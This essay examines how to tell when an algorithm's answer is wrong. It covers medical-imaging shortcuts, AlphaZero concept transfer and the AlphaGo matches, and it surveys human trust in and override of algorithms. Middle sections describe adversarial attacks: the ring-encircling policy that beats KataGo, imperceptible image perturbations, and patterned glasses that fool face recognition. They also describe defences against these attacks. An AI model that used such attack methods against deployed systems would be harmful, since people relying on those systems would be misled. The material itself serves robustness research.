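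Banerjee and colleagues took a network trained to detect disease, kept its internal features fixed and trained only a new final layer to predict race. It identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.86. The network's features therefore contained information about race, so its diagnoses could have depended on race, but the experiment doesn't show that they did. A better test would be to retrain the network on patients chosen so that race no longer predicts the disease, as Zech and colleagues did with hospitals, and see whether its diagnoses change.

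### Using outcomes that experts did not define

An algorithm can't show that radiologists' grades are wrong if it is judged against those grades, so researchers need to test it against an outcome that does not come from radiologists.

In data studied by a group of American researchers, Black patients reported more knee pain than other patients, even when radiologists had given their X-rays the same arthritis grade. The extra pain might have come from causes outside the knee, such as stress, or the grading scale might have missed some of the damage. The researchers trained a network on 25,049 knee X-rays to predict how much pain each patient reported in that knee, then tested it on 11,320 X-rays from other patients.

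The racial gap was 10.6 points on the pain scale. Adjusting for the radiologists' grade reduced it by 9%, to 9.7 points, and adjusting for the network's score reduced it by 43%, to 6.1. This suggests that much of the unexplained pain had a cause visible in the knee.

Networks can predict race from X-rays, so this one might have learned to recognise Black patients and predict more pain for them, which would also have accounted for part of the gap. The researchers checked by looking within racial groups, where recognising race doesn't help, and the network still predicted pain better than the grade did. So it must have learned something else about pain, although this doesn't prove that the whole 43% came from damage in the knee.

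In another experiment, the researchers trained a network on data with no Black patients, so it could not learn that Black patients report more pain. It still accounted for roughly a fifth of the racial gap in pain, 2.3 times as much as the radiologists' grade did. Networks trained on equally large but more diverse groups accounted for 4.9 times as much as the grade on average. The researchers think the diverse data helped the networks learn more of the relevant signs. That seems likely, but recognising race could also explain part of the difference.

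The network explained only 16% of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10% for the grade. The researchers couldn't say which features it used, and they had not tested it in an independent population. They found no sign that it depended on one recruitment site, which makes it less likely that the network was using differences between hospitals as a shortcut.

In a 2022 study, Mullainathan and Obermeyer compared emergency doctors' decisions about whom to test for a heart attack with a model's estimates of each patient's risk, based on the medical record. When a doctor didn't test a patient with a high estimate, either the model was wrong or the doctor had missed something, so the researchers checked what happened to these patients later. Many of them went on to have serious heart problems or die. Doctors also tested many patients with low estimates who gained nothing from the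 test.

That study used patients' later outcomes, not the doctor's opinion, to decide who was right. Without those outcomes, the researchers would have had test results only for patients the doctors chose to test, which is the selective-labels problem again. But later outcomes can mislead too, because an undiagnosed heart attack doesn't appear in the records and a patient may die of something else.

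Outcomes also reflect the care people receive, which is why the asthma model matched real deaths but was still dangerous to use for admissions. Two people with the same damage can report different amounts of pain. An outcome that experts didn't define lets an algorithm prove them wrong, but someone still has to check what else affects that outcome.

### Trying it on future patients

A randomised trial can test whether people do better when the pattern is used to change some decisions. The evidence on the knee network doesn't include such a trial. In a simulation, replacing the radiologists' grade with the network's score raised the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for replacement surgery from 11% to 22%. The researchers call this analysis speculative because they couldn't observe how doctors decided on surgery or whether using the score would help patients.

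A trial could enrol patients with severe pain, a low arthritis grade and a high score from the network, and offer surgery to a random half of them. If surgery relieved their pain, doctors would have a reason to act on the score. To show that the network had identified the right patients, the trial would also need to include people with equally severe pain but low scores, and find that surgery helped them less. Patients who know they have had surgery may report less pain for that reason alone, but this should affect the high-score and low-score groups about equally.

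Mullainathan and Obermeyer came closer to a trial by comparing hospital shifts that test more patients with shifts that test fewer. Patients don't choose their shift on that basis, so this is a little like assigning more or less testing at random. The comparison supported the model, since more testing appeared to help the patients it rated high-risk. It is still weaker evidence than a trial, because shifts that test more may differ in other ways.

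Even a good trial can leave the pattern unexplained. Imagine a trial in which Mount Sinai and NIH share a queue of X-rays, and the pneumonia network decides which ones radiologists read first. Patients might benefit because the network moves X-rays from Mount Sinai, where pneumonia is more common, to the front. The trial would correctly show that the queue worked for these two hospitals, but the benefit could disappear in Indiana. Trials are also often too small to detect rare harms.

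### Teaching the pattern to grandmasters

Researchers can also test a pattern by trying to teach it to experts. If people can learn it from a few examples and then use it in new cases, it is probably more than a quirk of those examples. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play chess better than any human, without studying human games.

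The researchers looked for concepts inside AlphaZero's neural network. They represented each concept as a list of numbers, *v*, which can be multiplied by the network's internal activity, *z*, to give a score for a position. AlphaZero chooses a move by comparing possible continuations. For a concept that AlphaZero pursues, the score must be at least as high at every step of the continuation it prefers as at the same step of a worse one:

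*v* · *z*(preferred, step *t*) ≥ *v* · *z*(worse, step *t*), for every *t*

For a concept that AlphaZero avoids, the method reverses the inequality. Many lists satisfy these conditions, so it chooses the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which tends to make most of them zero.

Most of the resulting concepts were unsuitable for teaching. For each concept, the researchers looked for an earlier version of AlphaZero that still had something to learn, meaning that it chose the same move as the final version in less than 20% of the concept's example positions. This eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. They then trained the earlier version on some of the examples and tested it on others. It improved more than when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Finally, they dropped 27.1% of the remaining concepts because patterns from human games described them about as well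 as patterns from AlphaZero's games.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the human experiment. The researchers assigned each player three or four concepts, different for each player, without telling them what the concepts were. The players first solved four puzzles per concept, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers divided the puzzles at random between the first and last rounds.

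| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they improved from 25% correct to 47%. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move near Black's king, then retreated it to the same square. The weakened king later made it worthwhile for White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would have lost. This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for that concept at first, and two of four after studying the solutions.

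The evidence that the grandmasters learned the concepts is encouraging but weak. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about 11% of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would make luck a very unlikely explanation. But the usual calculation gives a standard error of at least 0.3 for eight rises and two falls that add up to a gain of 11 puzzles, so the result is less certain than the reported error indicates.

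The grandmasters may also have learned something more general, such as to consider stranger moves. The researchers mention this possibility but think it is less likely for players at this level. They could have tested it by having some grandmasters study random AlphaZero positions and comparing the gains, as they did with the earlier version of AlphaZero.

The experiment counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. It therefore tested whether people could learn to predict AlphaZero's choices, and did not measure whether they won more games afterwards. AlphaZero's strength makes its moves a good guide, and other strong chess programs can check them.

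In medicine, successfully teaching a pattern to experts would be much weaker evidence that it is valid. Radiologists could easily learn that a metal token goes with pneumonia, and they would then make the same mistake as the network at the next hospital. Experts' failure to learn a pattern also doesn't show that it is false. The radiologists who couldn't recognise a filtered image as an X-ray had little hope of learning to read race from it, but the networks still predicted race accurately.

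## When an algorithm's answer looks absurd, is it wrong?

Some of an algorithm's answers look like mistakes that no competent person would make. Experts have been right to dismiss some of these answers and wrong to dismiss others, and the board game Go has examples of both. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Each tries to surround more territory than the other, and captures a group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it.

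In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games against Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world. Its 37th move in the second game put a stone on the fifth line from the edge. Go players generally believed that such a move gave the opponent too much territory so early in the game, and professional commentators at first thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and professionals came to regard Move 37 as excellent. DeepMind reported that a network trained on human games had estimated the chance of a human playing it at about 1 in 10,000. A low estimate like this means that people would rarely play the move, which isn't enough to conclude that the move is bad.

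Three days later, in the fourth game, Lee played an unexpected 78th move and AlphaGo answered it badly. AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning stayed near 70% for several more moves, then fell sharply. It began to play moves that looked absurd to the commentators and were in fact bad, and it lost the game, its only defeat of the match. So Move 37 had not shown that AlphaGo's strange moves were always strong.

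### How a weak player beats KataGo

KataGo is a Go program that is much stronger than AlphaGo was in 2016. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program solely to beat KataGo. This attacker could run KataGo's neural network on any position, which helped it predict KataGo's replies. The attacker won 97% of 1,000 games at a setting where KataGo plays much better than the best humans. When KataGo examined about 10 million positions per move, which can take more than an hour, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

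The attacker is a poor player that loses to amateurs. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo doesn't protect the ring until it is too late. For most of the game, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning is above 99%, and often drops only one move before the capture.

People can use the trick too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the attacker's games and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. The researcher even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose.

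KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. The original attacker lost all 50 games in one test against an updated version, but began winning again after more training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions and tried two other defences. In one, they alternated nine times between training KataGo against an attacker and training the attacker against the improved KataGo. In the other, they built a new program around a vision transformer, a network that can directly relate distant parts of the board. KataGo's developer had suggested that the usual networks use local shapes to judge whether a group is safe, a method that could fail for a large ring.

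| Program under attack | Positions examined per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, before the defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

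The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary of the work. The researchers used different attackers for different programs, so small differences between rows mean little. The defended programs usually beat the attacks they had trained against, but new attackers found rings of other shapes and sizes that a human would handle just as easily. The researchers also found an attack without a ring, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version when KataGo examined 512 positions per move.

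The defences did make attacks require more computation. One new attacker won 81% of games against the nine-round version at 512 positions per move but only 4% at 4,096. Ju, Wu and colleagues report in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* that mixing transformer layers with conventional ones cut an attack's success from 70% to 24%, but they measured this on 24 recorded games. Tseng and colleagues had already found that stopping a fixed attack is easy, so training a new attacker against the mixed network would be a more useful test.

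KataGo has continued training since May 2024, so these success rates may not apply to the current version. Its ordinary play is still far above human level. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 in July 2026, but he began each game with a two-stone advantage. He had put his chance of winning at about 10%, according to Chosun Online's *AIに勝った「人間の囲碁」* (2026). International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* describes how, in the game he lost, he struggled to answer an unfamiliar move and later miscalculated. A professional still has good reason to take KataGo's strange moves seriously, unless a move lets the opponent capture a ring of its stones.

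We would doubt that a person who missed such an obvious danger was a Go master, because people usually learn to protect their stones long before they learn anything subtle. KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself, and Tseng and colleagues suspect this caused the weakness, since playing an opponent with the same blind spot does little to correct it.

### Where absurd answers come from

Sometimes the algorithm works as designed and the input is wrong. In 2021, a healthy 32-year-old journalist in Liverpool received an early invitation for a COVID-19 vaccine because his medical record listed his height as 6.2 centimetres instead of 6 feet 2 inches. The software had calculated a body-mass index of about 28,000, far above the 40 that qualified people for priority. With his true height, it would have been about 30. The invitation alone might have seemed only slightly odd, but anyone who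 saw the body-mass index would have known something was wrong.

In other cases the input is correct but unlike anything in the algorithm's training or testing. Volvo developed a system for detecting large animals on the road and tested it on moose in Sweden. In 2017, the company said it had trouble with kangaroos in Australia. The system used the ground to judge distance, so a kangaroo seemed farther away in mid-hop and closer when it landed.

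An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to cause an error. In 2014, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy changed a photograph of a panda so slightly that people could not see the difference. An image-recognition network then labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. The alteration can also be a physical object. Sharif and colleagues designed patterned glasses that made a face-recognition system identify a female researcher as a male colleague 88% of the time.

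Tiny changes can have a large effect because there are many of them. Suppose a network's score for "gibbon" is a weighted sum of 150,000 numbers describing the image, and each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. Changing every number by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score adds 15 to it (150,000 × 0.01 × 0.01). If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel out, and the score typically moves by only about 0.04. Real networks are more complicated, but this is why a network can classify images correctly despite ordinary noise and still fail when someone chooses the changes to mislead it.

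Language models can produce false statements without anyone tampering with the input. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The researchers argue that a model cannot work out a fact like this from general patterns. If 20% of the birthdays in its training data appear only once, they expect a model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after only its first stage of training. Most tests also give no credit for "I don't know", which rewards guessing. DeepSeek-V3 dates from late 2024, and newer models may decline such questions more often.

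Invented answers often look normal. In June 2025, the High Court in London ruled on the conduct of a solicitor who had relied on legal research his client had done partly with AI tools. Of the 45 cases cited, 18 did not exist. A made-up case with a plausible name and date doesn't look absurd, even to a lawyer, so the lawyer has to look it up to know whether it's real.

### Are adversarial examples mistakes or knowledge?

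*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that images contain patterns that people can't perceive but that do predict the right label. It calls these patterns non-robust features, because a tiny change to the image can reverse them. On this view, the altered panda photograph contains real signs of a gibbon, so the network's answer doesn't show that it never learned what a gibbon looks like.

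In their main experiment, the researchers made imperceptible changes to pictures of dogs until a network labeled them as cats, then recorded the label as "cat". They did the same for other kinds of object and trained a second network only on these pictures with their apparently wrong labels. When tested on ordinary photographs, the second network often gave the correct labels. To a person, every "cat" it had trained on looked like something else, so it must have learned about cats from the imperceptible changes.

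Critics replied that the first network had trained on correctly labelled pictures, so the alterations could have carried its knowledge into the second network. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accept that this happens but argue that only non-robust features could have carried the knowledge. They seem to be right, but their argument doesn't show whether the features belong to cats or to the way networks process pictures of cats.

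Philosophers of science call the second possibility an artefact, which is a regular pattern that arises from the interaction between an instrument and the world. For example, a train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes. Someone who doesn't know about the Doppler effect might think that the horn itself has changed, but with that knowledge they could use the drop to work out the train's speed. Non-robust features might likewise be useful for prediction but misleading until we know where they come from.

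One way to investigate is to check whether different methods find the same pattern. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) tried this with several ways of training networks. Non-robust features worked well for networks trained on labelled pictures but were much less useful to networks trained on pictures without labels. Ordinary image features were useful to both. This is some evidence that non-robust features depend on the training method, although a real pattern could also be easier for some methods to use than others.

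Adversarial examples may also have more than one cause. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes those that exploit non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit a blind spot in one network. An adversarial example that fools many separately trained networks is less likely to be such a bug.

Even if Ilyas and colleagues are right, "gibbon" is the wrong answer for the panda, because someone added the signs of a gibbon to a picture that has no gibbon in it. The dispute matters more when nobody has altered the input. If a network gives a strange reading of an untouched X-ray, it may have picked up a predictive pattern that no radiologist can see, in which case the reading could be correct. It could also have picked up a shortcut. The way to find out which is to use the tests in the previous section.

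### How much does it matter that an answer looks absurd?

An absurd appearance counts against an answer only if wrong answers look absurd more often than right ones. The likelihood ratio measures how much more often:

likelihood ratio = P(looks absurd | wrong) / P(looks absurd | right)

As in the earlier calculations, this ratio multiplies the odds, here the odds that the answer is wrong.

Suppose a hospital's software calculates 10,000 drug doses and gets 2% of them wrong. Pharmacists, who know roughly what the doses should be, find 40% of the wrong doses absurd but only 0.1% of the right ones. A wrong dose is therefore 400 times as likely to look absurd as a right one (a likelihood ratio of 400). In total, 80 wrong doses and about 10 right ones look absurd, so a dose that looks absurd has an 89% chance of being wrong, even though the software is right 98% of the time.

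Now suppose a program much stronger than any human plays 10,000 moves of Go, and 5% of them are bad. Professionals find 10% of the bad moves absurd, but also 4% of the good ones, because they don't understand the game as well as the program does. So 50 bad moves and 380 good ones look absurd to them. The likelihood ratio is only 2.5, and a move that looks absurd has a 12% chance of being bad. That is more than double the original 5%, but the move is still probably good.

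These numbers are invented, and real ratios also vary within a field. Move 37 broke a rule of thumb drawn from human games, where such moves were rare. But a player can check that an abandoned ring of stones will die by counting the empty points around it and reading a few moves ahead. Strong players do sacrifice stones, but rarely a group that decides the game. An expert who finds an answer absurd should therefore ask whether it breaks a habit of the field or contradicts something that anyone can verify.

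A hospital can estimate its own ratio by asking pharmacists to mark absurd-looking doses before anyone knows whether the doses are right. If pharmacists mark them afterwards, the outcome may influence what they remember thinking.

The ratio also shows why a normal appearance is weak evidence that a language model's answer is right. If 20% of a model's legal citations are invented and lawyers find only 5% of the invented ones odd, a citation that looks normal still has a 19% chance of being invented, even if no real citation looks odd.

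### What one absurd error implies about other answers

If an algorithm has made 100 errors in 10,000 test cases, one more leaves its error rate at about 1%, however absurd the error is. People often lose much more trust in the algorithm than this change justifies, a habit known as algorithm aversion. But an absurd error can reveal a group of cases in which the algorithm is unreliable, and its average accuracy is a poor guide to how it performs on those.

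The size of the group depends on the cause. The journalist's height may have been a single mistake. But if a clinic's form confuses feet with centimetres, hundreds of patients may have impossible records, and many of the resulting answers may not look absurd. The kangaroo problem affects a whole species but gives little reason to distrust the system's detection of moose.

It also matters whether someone can choose the cases the algorithm faces. Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited KataGo's weakness before them, although many players had used the program since 2019. The weakness hardly matters to a professional who uses KataGo to study ordinary games, but an opponent who knows the trick could use it to win most games against the program. Similarly, criminals who learn of one absurd error in a bank's fraud detector can trigger it repeatedly. The detector's accuracy on last year's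 payments would then be a poor guide to its accuracy on the criminals' payments.

### Checking a single answer

The first things to check are the inputs and any intermediate results, since these are usually the easiest to verify. They may include impossible values, wrong units, values the software filled in for missing entries, or someone else's records. If correcting an input makes the answer sensible, the dispute is probably over. If every input is correct, the next step is to find out whether the algorithm's makers tested it on cases like this one.

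The next check is to rerun the algorithm with small changes that shouldn't affect its answer, such as cropping an image slightly or rewording a question. If the answer changes, it deserves little weight. For a language model, asking again in a new conversation can be enough. DeepSeek-V3's three birthdays could not all be right, so even without knowing the true date, the user could tell that its answers were guesses.

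An answer that stays the same may still be wrong. KataGo loses to rings of many shapes, and its confidence stays high through most of the game. It then helps to change something that should matter if the expert is right. Wang and colleagues compared a position containing a closed ring with one in which a single stone's difference left the ring open. Parts of KataGo's network responded very differently to the two, which suggests that the closed ring caused the mistakes.

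A final check is to compare the answer with that of an independently built model, though two programs from different companies may be less independent than they look. The attacker had trained only against KataGo, yet it also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other programs that play better than humans. These rates are low, but the attacker loses to amateurs, so it should win almost no games against such programs. When people used the trick themselves, it worked on both programs and on several others.

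Most of these programs learned by playing against themselves, so their agreement that a ring is safe would add little evidence. A second opinion is more useful if it comes from a different method. In Go, that could be a simple program that only counts the empty points around each group. It would play terribly, but it could warn that the ring is running out of space.

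## Can people tell when the algorithm is wrong?

An expert who overrides an algorithm improves on it only if the overrides come mostly when the algorithm is wrong. Psychologists first asked a simpler question, whether people trust algorithms too little or too much, and found opposite results in different experiments.

### Too little trust or too much

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five studies with 2,367 participants in total. In the first, 361 people played admissions officers at a business school. They read facts about past applicants, such as test scores and interview quality, and forecast how each had ranked among their classmates. A statistical model made forecasts from the same facts. One group first saw how accurate the model's forecasts were for 15 students, another saw how accurate their own were, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Everyone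 then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on 10 more students, earning $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the student's actual rank.

The model was more accurate than the people in all five studies. But participants who had seen it perform, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat the human forecasts. The researchers think people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. They call this reluctance to use the algorithm "algorithm aversion". The term now also covers any case in which someone rejects an algorithm's advice but would have taken it from an equally accurate person.

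Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the reverse. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, gave them advice and let them guess again. Everyone got the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound below the truth. Some read that an algorithm had produced it and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm simply took the average. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

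weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

On average, people moved 45% of the way from their first guess toward the advice when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm, and 30% when it was labeled as coming from other people. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds and was advised 163 would move to 152 with the algorithm label and 149 with the other.

These results are compatible. As Logg and colleagues point out, participants in the 2015 studies who hadn't seen the model perform chose it more often than they chose a person. The people guessing weights hadn't seen their algorithm make mistakes either. The comparisons also differed, because the 2015 participants usually chose between the model and themselves, and people give their own opinions too much weight whatever the source of the advice. When Logg and colleagues had participants choose between an algorithm's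 estimate and their own, the preference for algorithms weakened.

Even the people who "appreciated" the algorithm used it too little. A weight of 0.5 is about right for advice from one random person, but this advice was the average of 415 guesses and deserved more. In another experiment, 70 national security experts who made forecasts for a living relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

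### How selective an override has to be

Both sets of experiments measured how much people trust an algorithm in general. Someone could trust it the right amount overall and still reject advice that is correct.

Suppose an algorithm answers yes-or-no questions and is right in a share *a* of them. A person rejects its answer with probability *w* when it is wrong and *r* when it is right. These rejections meet the earlier condition for human correction, being right more often than wrong, only if

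*w* / *r* > *a* / (1 − *a*)

If the algorithm is right 80% of the time, the person must be more than four times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one for overrides to improve accuracy. At 90% the ratio must be above nine, and at 99% above 99. Becoming more sceptical usually makes people reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones, so it may not help.

Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations.

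### Doctors and a worthless label

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors would notice that an AI was wrong if they could see the results. In two experiments, 223 doctors each treated 60 fictitious patients for an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as barely sensitive, but the labels were unrelated to whether patients recovered. For each patient, the doctor chose whether to give the drug and then immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

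In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, the drug worked equally well for everyone. In the second, with 118, it had no effect. Afterwards, the doctors rated its effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug.

| Experiment and label | Recovery with drug | Recovery without it | Patients treated | Average rating | Correct rating |
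|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, highly sensitive | 70% | 20% | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| 1, barely sensitive | 70% | 20% | 56% | 51 | 50 |
| 2, highly sensitive | 70% | 70% | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| 2, barely sensitive | 70% | 70% | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

The doctors treated more of the patients labelled as sensitive and came to believe the drug worked better on them. This looks like automation bias, accepting an algorithm's conclusion despite having enough evidence to reject it.

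In the first experiment, though, the doctors gave the drug to more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so about 65% of that group recovered, compared with about 48% of the others. A doctor who compared the two groups without accounting for treatment would have thought the label was right. As with the asthma patients, people acted on a prediction and so changed the outcomes that might have tested it.

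The second experiment is more damaging, because every patient had the same chance of recovery. A typical doctor left about 19 "barely sensitive" patients untreated and saw 13 of them recover, much the same rate as among the 11 or so who got the drug. That should have raised doubts about the drug, yet doctors still gave it an average rating of 47 for this group. Some doctors may have misunderstood the scale and reported the percentage of treated patients who recovered, since the ratings for the "highly sensitive" groups are close to 70. But treated patients recovered at the same rate under both labels, so that mistake can't explain the 20-point gap in ratings between the groups.

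The doctors had no medical knowledge to check the label against, and nobody told them whether the AI had been validated. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to it may have been reasonable. It's also unclear whether it mattered much that the labels came from an AI. The doctors may have trusted them because they looked like official categories. The same team had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public, using labels not attributed to an AI, and doctors who considered the AI more reliable did not follow its labels detectably more.

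In surveys, by contrast, people side with the doctor. *German medical students´ views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine* reports that 82.5% of 833 students would follow the physician over a well-tested and accurate algorithm, and 8.4% agreed with following the algorithm. In 18 studies reviewed in *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, majorities of 64% to 86% said that a doctor who disagreed with an AI would rely on their own judgment or ask a senior colleague. The results may differ because the survey questions assume that the doctor already has an opinion, while the doctors treating an invented disease had none. People seem to rely too heavily on an algorithm unless they already have an opinion, which they then trust too much.

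### Radiologists with an opinion of their own

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) had professional radiologists estimate the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's predictions and sometimes with the patient's clinical history. The history improved their assessments, but the AI's predictions did not on average. The predictions helped when the AI was confident and made the assessments worse when it was uncertain.

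Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists' estimates with what Bayes' rule would recommend and found two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own. They also treated the AI's information as independent of their own, although both came from the same image, an error called correlation neglect. The first error makes people move too little towards the AI's estimate and the second can make them move too far, so telling radiologists to trust the AI more, or less, wouldn't fix both. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists can correct these errors, it is usually better to have either the AI or a radiologist decide a case alone than to have a radiologist decide with AI assistance.

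In Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues' *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), four radiologists acted as second readers of mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The first reader, chosen at random, was either a commercial AI or one of five other radiologists. The second reader saw the first reader's marks and could accept them, dismiss them or add new ones. In a random half of the cases, the second reader also learned whether the marks came from the AI or a person.

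The second readers were fairly selective. Across 1,760 readings of single breasts, the first reader was wrong in 446, and the second reader corrected 213 of these, or 48%. The first reader was right in the other 1,314, and the second reader wrongly changed 68 of these, or 5%. The ratio of *w* to *r* was therefore about nine. Because the first readers were right in 75% of readings, the ratio had to be above three for accuracy to improve, and accuracy rose to 83%. Most of the improvement came from reducing false alarms. Second readers removed 193 false alarms and added 55, whereas they found 20 missed cancers and dismissed 13 that the first reader had marked.

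Knowing who the first reader was seemed to help second readers correct errors. They corrected an error in 19.1% of the cases where they knew and 13.6% of those where they didn't. According to the study's abstract, the difference came from learning that the first reader was an AI, but the detailed results combine AI and human first readers.

Sossavi and colleagues also found that, after allowing for whether the first reader was right, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when that reader was the AI. They interpret this as a sign that radiologists scrutinise an AI more closely. But the AI's mistakes may just have been easier to spot, and the statistical model did not allow for how obvious a mistake was. The AI raised many more false alarms than the radiologists did. Second readers dismissed 63% of its false alarms triggered by large, harmless calcium deposits, but only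 21% of those triggered by benign masses.

The AI still made final decisions less accurate. They were right in 80.8% of readings when the AI read first and 85.0% when a radiologist did. A second reader can catch many, but not all, of a weaker first reader's extra mistakes. The study also doesn't show how second readers would behave in ordinary screening, where cancer is much rarer and a panel often settles disagreements.

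### Who was right about the loans?

Lending offers a clearer test than much of medicine, because a borrower either repays or doesn't. In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), co-author Tian Lu describes *The Power of Disagreement*, a field experiment in which loan evaluators worked with an algorithm that was already highly accurate. The researchers varied how much information the evaluators had about an applicant and whether they saw the main factors behind the algorithm's recommendation. The evaluators and the algorithm made better decisions together than either did alone.

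The gain came from a small number of well-chosen overrides. Evaluators were more likely to disagree, and more likely to be right, when the algorithm appeared to contradict itself, for example by recommending refusal while listing a long record of punctual repayment among its main factors. Seeing the factors made evaluators' disagreements more accurate but not much more frequent. Very frequent disagreement made decisions worse. A larger gap between human and algorithmic reasoning led to more disagreement but not to better decisions.

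Lu says that the collaboration reduced wrongful rejections without significantly increasing the number of borrowers who defaulted. The number of defaults is easy to check because approved borrowers' repayments are on record. The claim about wrongful rejections is subject to the selective-labels problem, so it depends on how the researchers established that rejected applicants would have repaid.

In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) study loan officers at a company that lends to small businesses. They estimate that officers add more to profits when they collect "soft" information, meaning facts that aren't in the standard data, and less when they are tired or averse to algorithms. But nobody observed the profits that the AI's own recommendations would have earned, so the result depends on how well the researchers estimated those profits.

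The college admissions experiment measured how much algorithms' scores influenced admissions officers, and it can't show who was right. The two algorithms predicted whether the university would admit an applicant, based on its past decisions, so an officer who departed from a score was not making a factual error. Among the 14,305 applicants whom the algorithms scored differently, showing the higher score raised the admission rate by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33. That is compatible with no effect, but also with a rise of about one point, which would be a quarter of these applicants' admission rate. If the scores were sometimes badly wrong, the officers' independence protected applicants from them, but it would also have led officers to disregard good advice.

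### When explanations help

The loan experiment suggests that an algorithm's reasons can help people spot its mistakes. Studies in medicine are less encouraging. In *Care to Explain?*, a 2024 experiment by Prinster and colleagues, 220 physicians read chest X-rays with advice presented as coming from an AI. Some of the advice was wrong. Each piece of advice came with either a highlighted region of the X-ray or a comparison with images from earlier cases.

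When the advice was right, physicians were right 92.8% of the time with the highlighted region and 85.3% with the comparison. When the advice was wrong, those figures fell to 23.6% and 26.1%. Highlighting therefore made physicians more willing to follow the advice but did not help them notice when it was wrong.

Highlighting might still be worth having, because on these figures it raises accuracy by 7.5 points when the AI's advice is right and lowers it by 2.5 when the advice is wrong. It therefore improves overall accuracy for any AI that is right more than a quarter of the time. An explanation can improve decisions just by persuading people to follow the AI. But laws and hospitals usually require explanations so that people can catch the AI's errors, and persuasion is a poor reason to expect that they will.

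*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps people do better than the AI only if it lets them verify the AI's answer. For example, if a program's answer is that a maze has a way out on the left, a line drawn from the entrance to that exit helps because anyone can check whether it crosses a wall. A list of the features that influenced the program does not help. Maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) support this argument. Explanations reduced people's reliance on wrong answers when the maze was hard to solve and the explanation made the answer much easier to check.

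A highlighted patch on an X-ray shows the radiologist where to look, but deciding whether the patch is pneumonia is as hard as before. A biopsy or an earlier X-ray of the same patient would do more to help the radiologist check the algorithm's answer.

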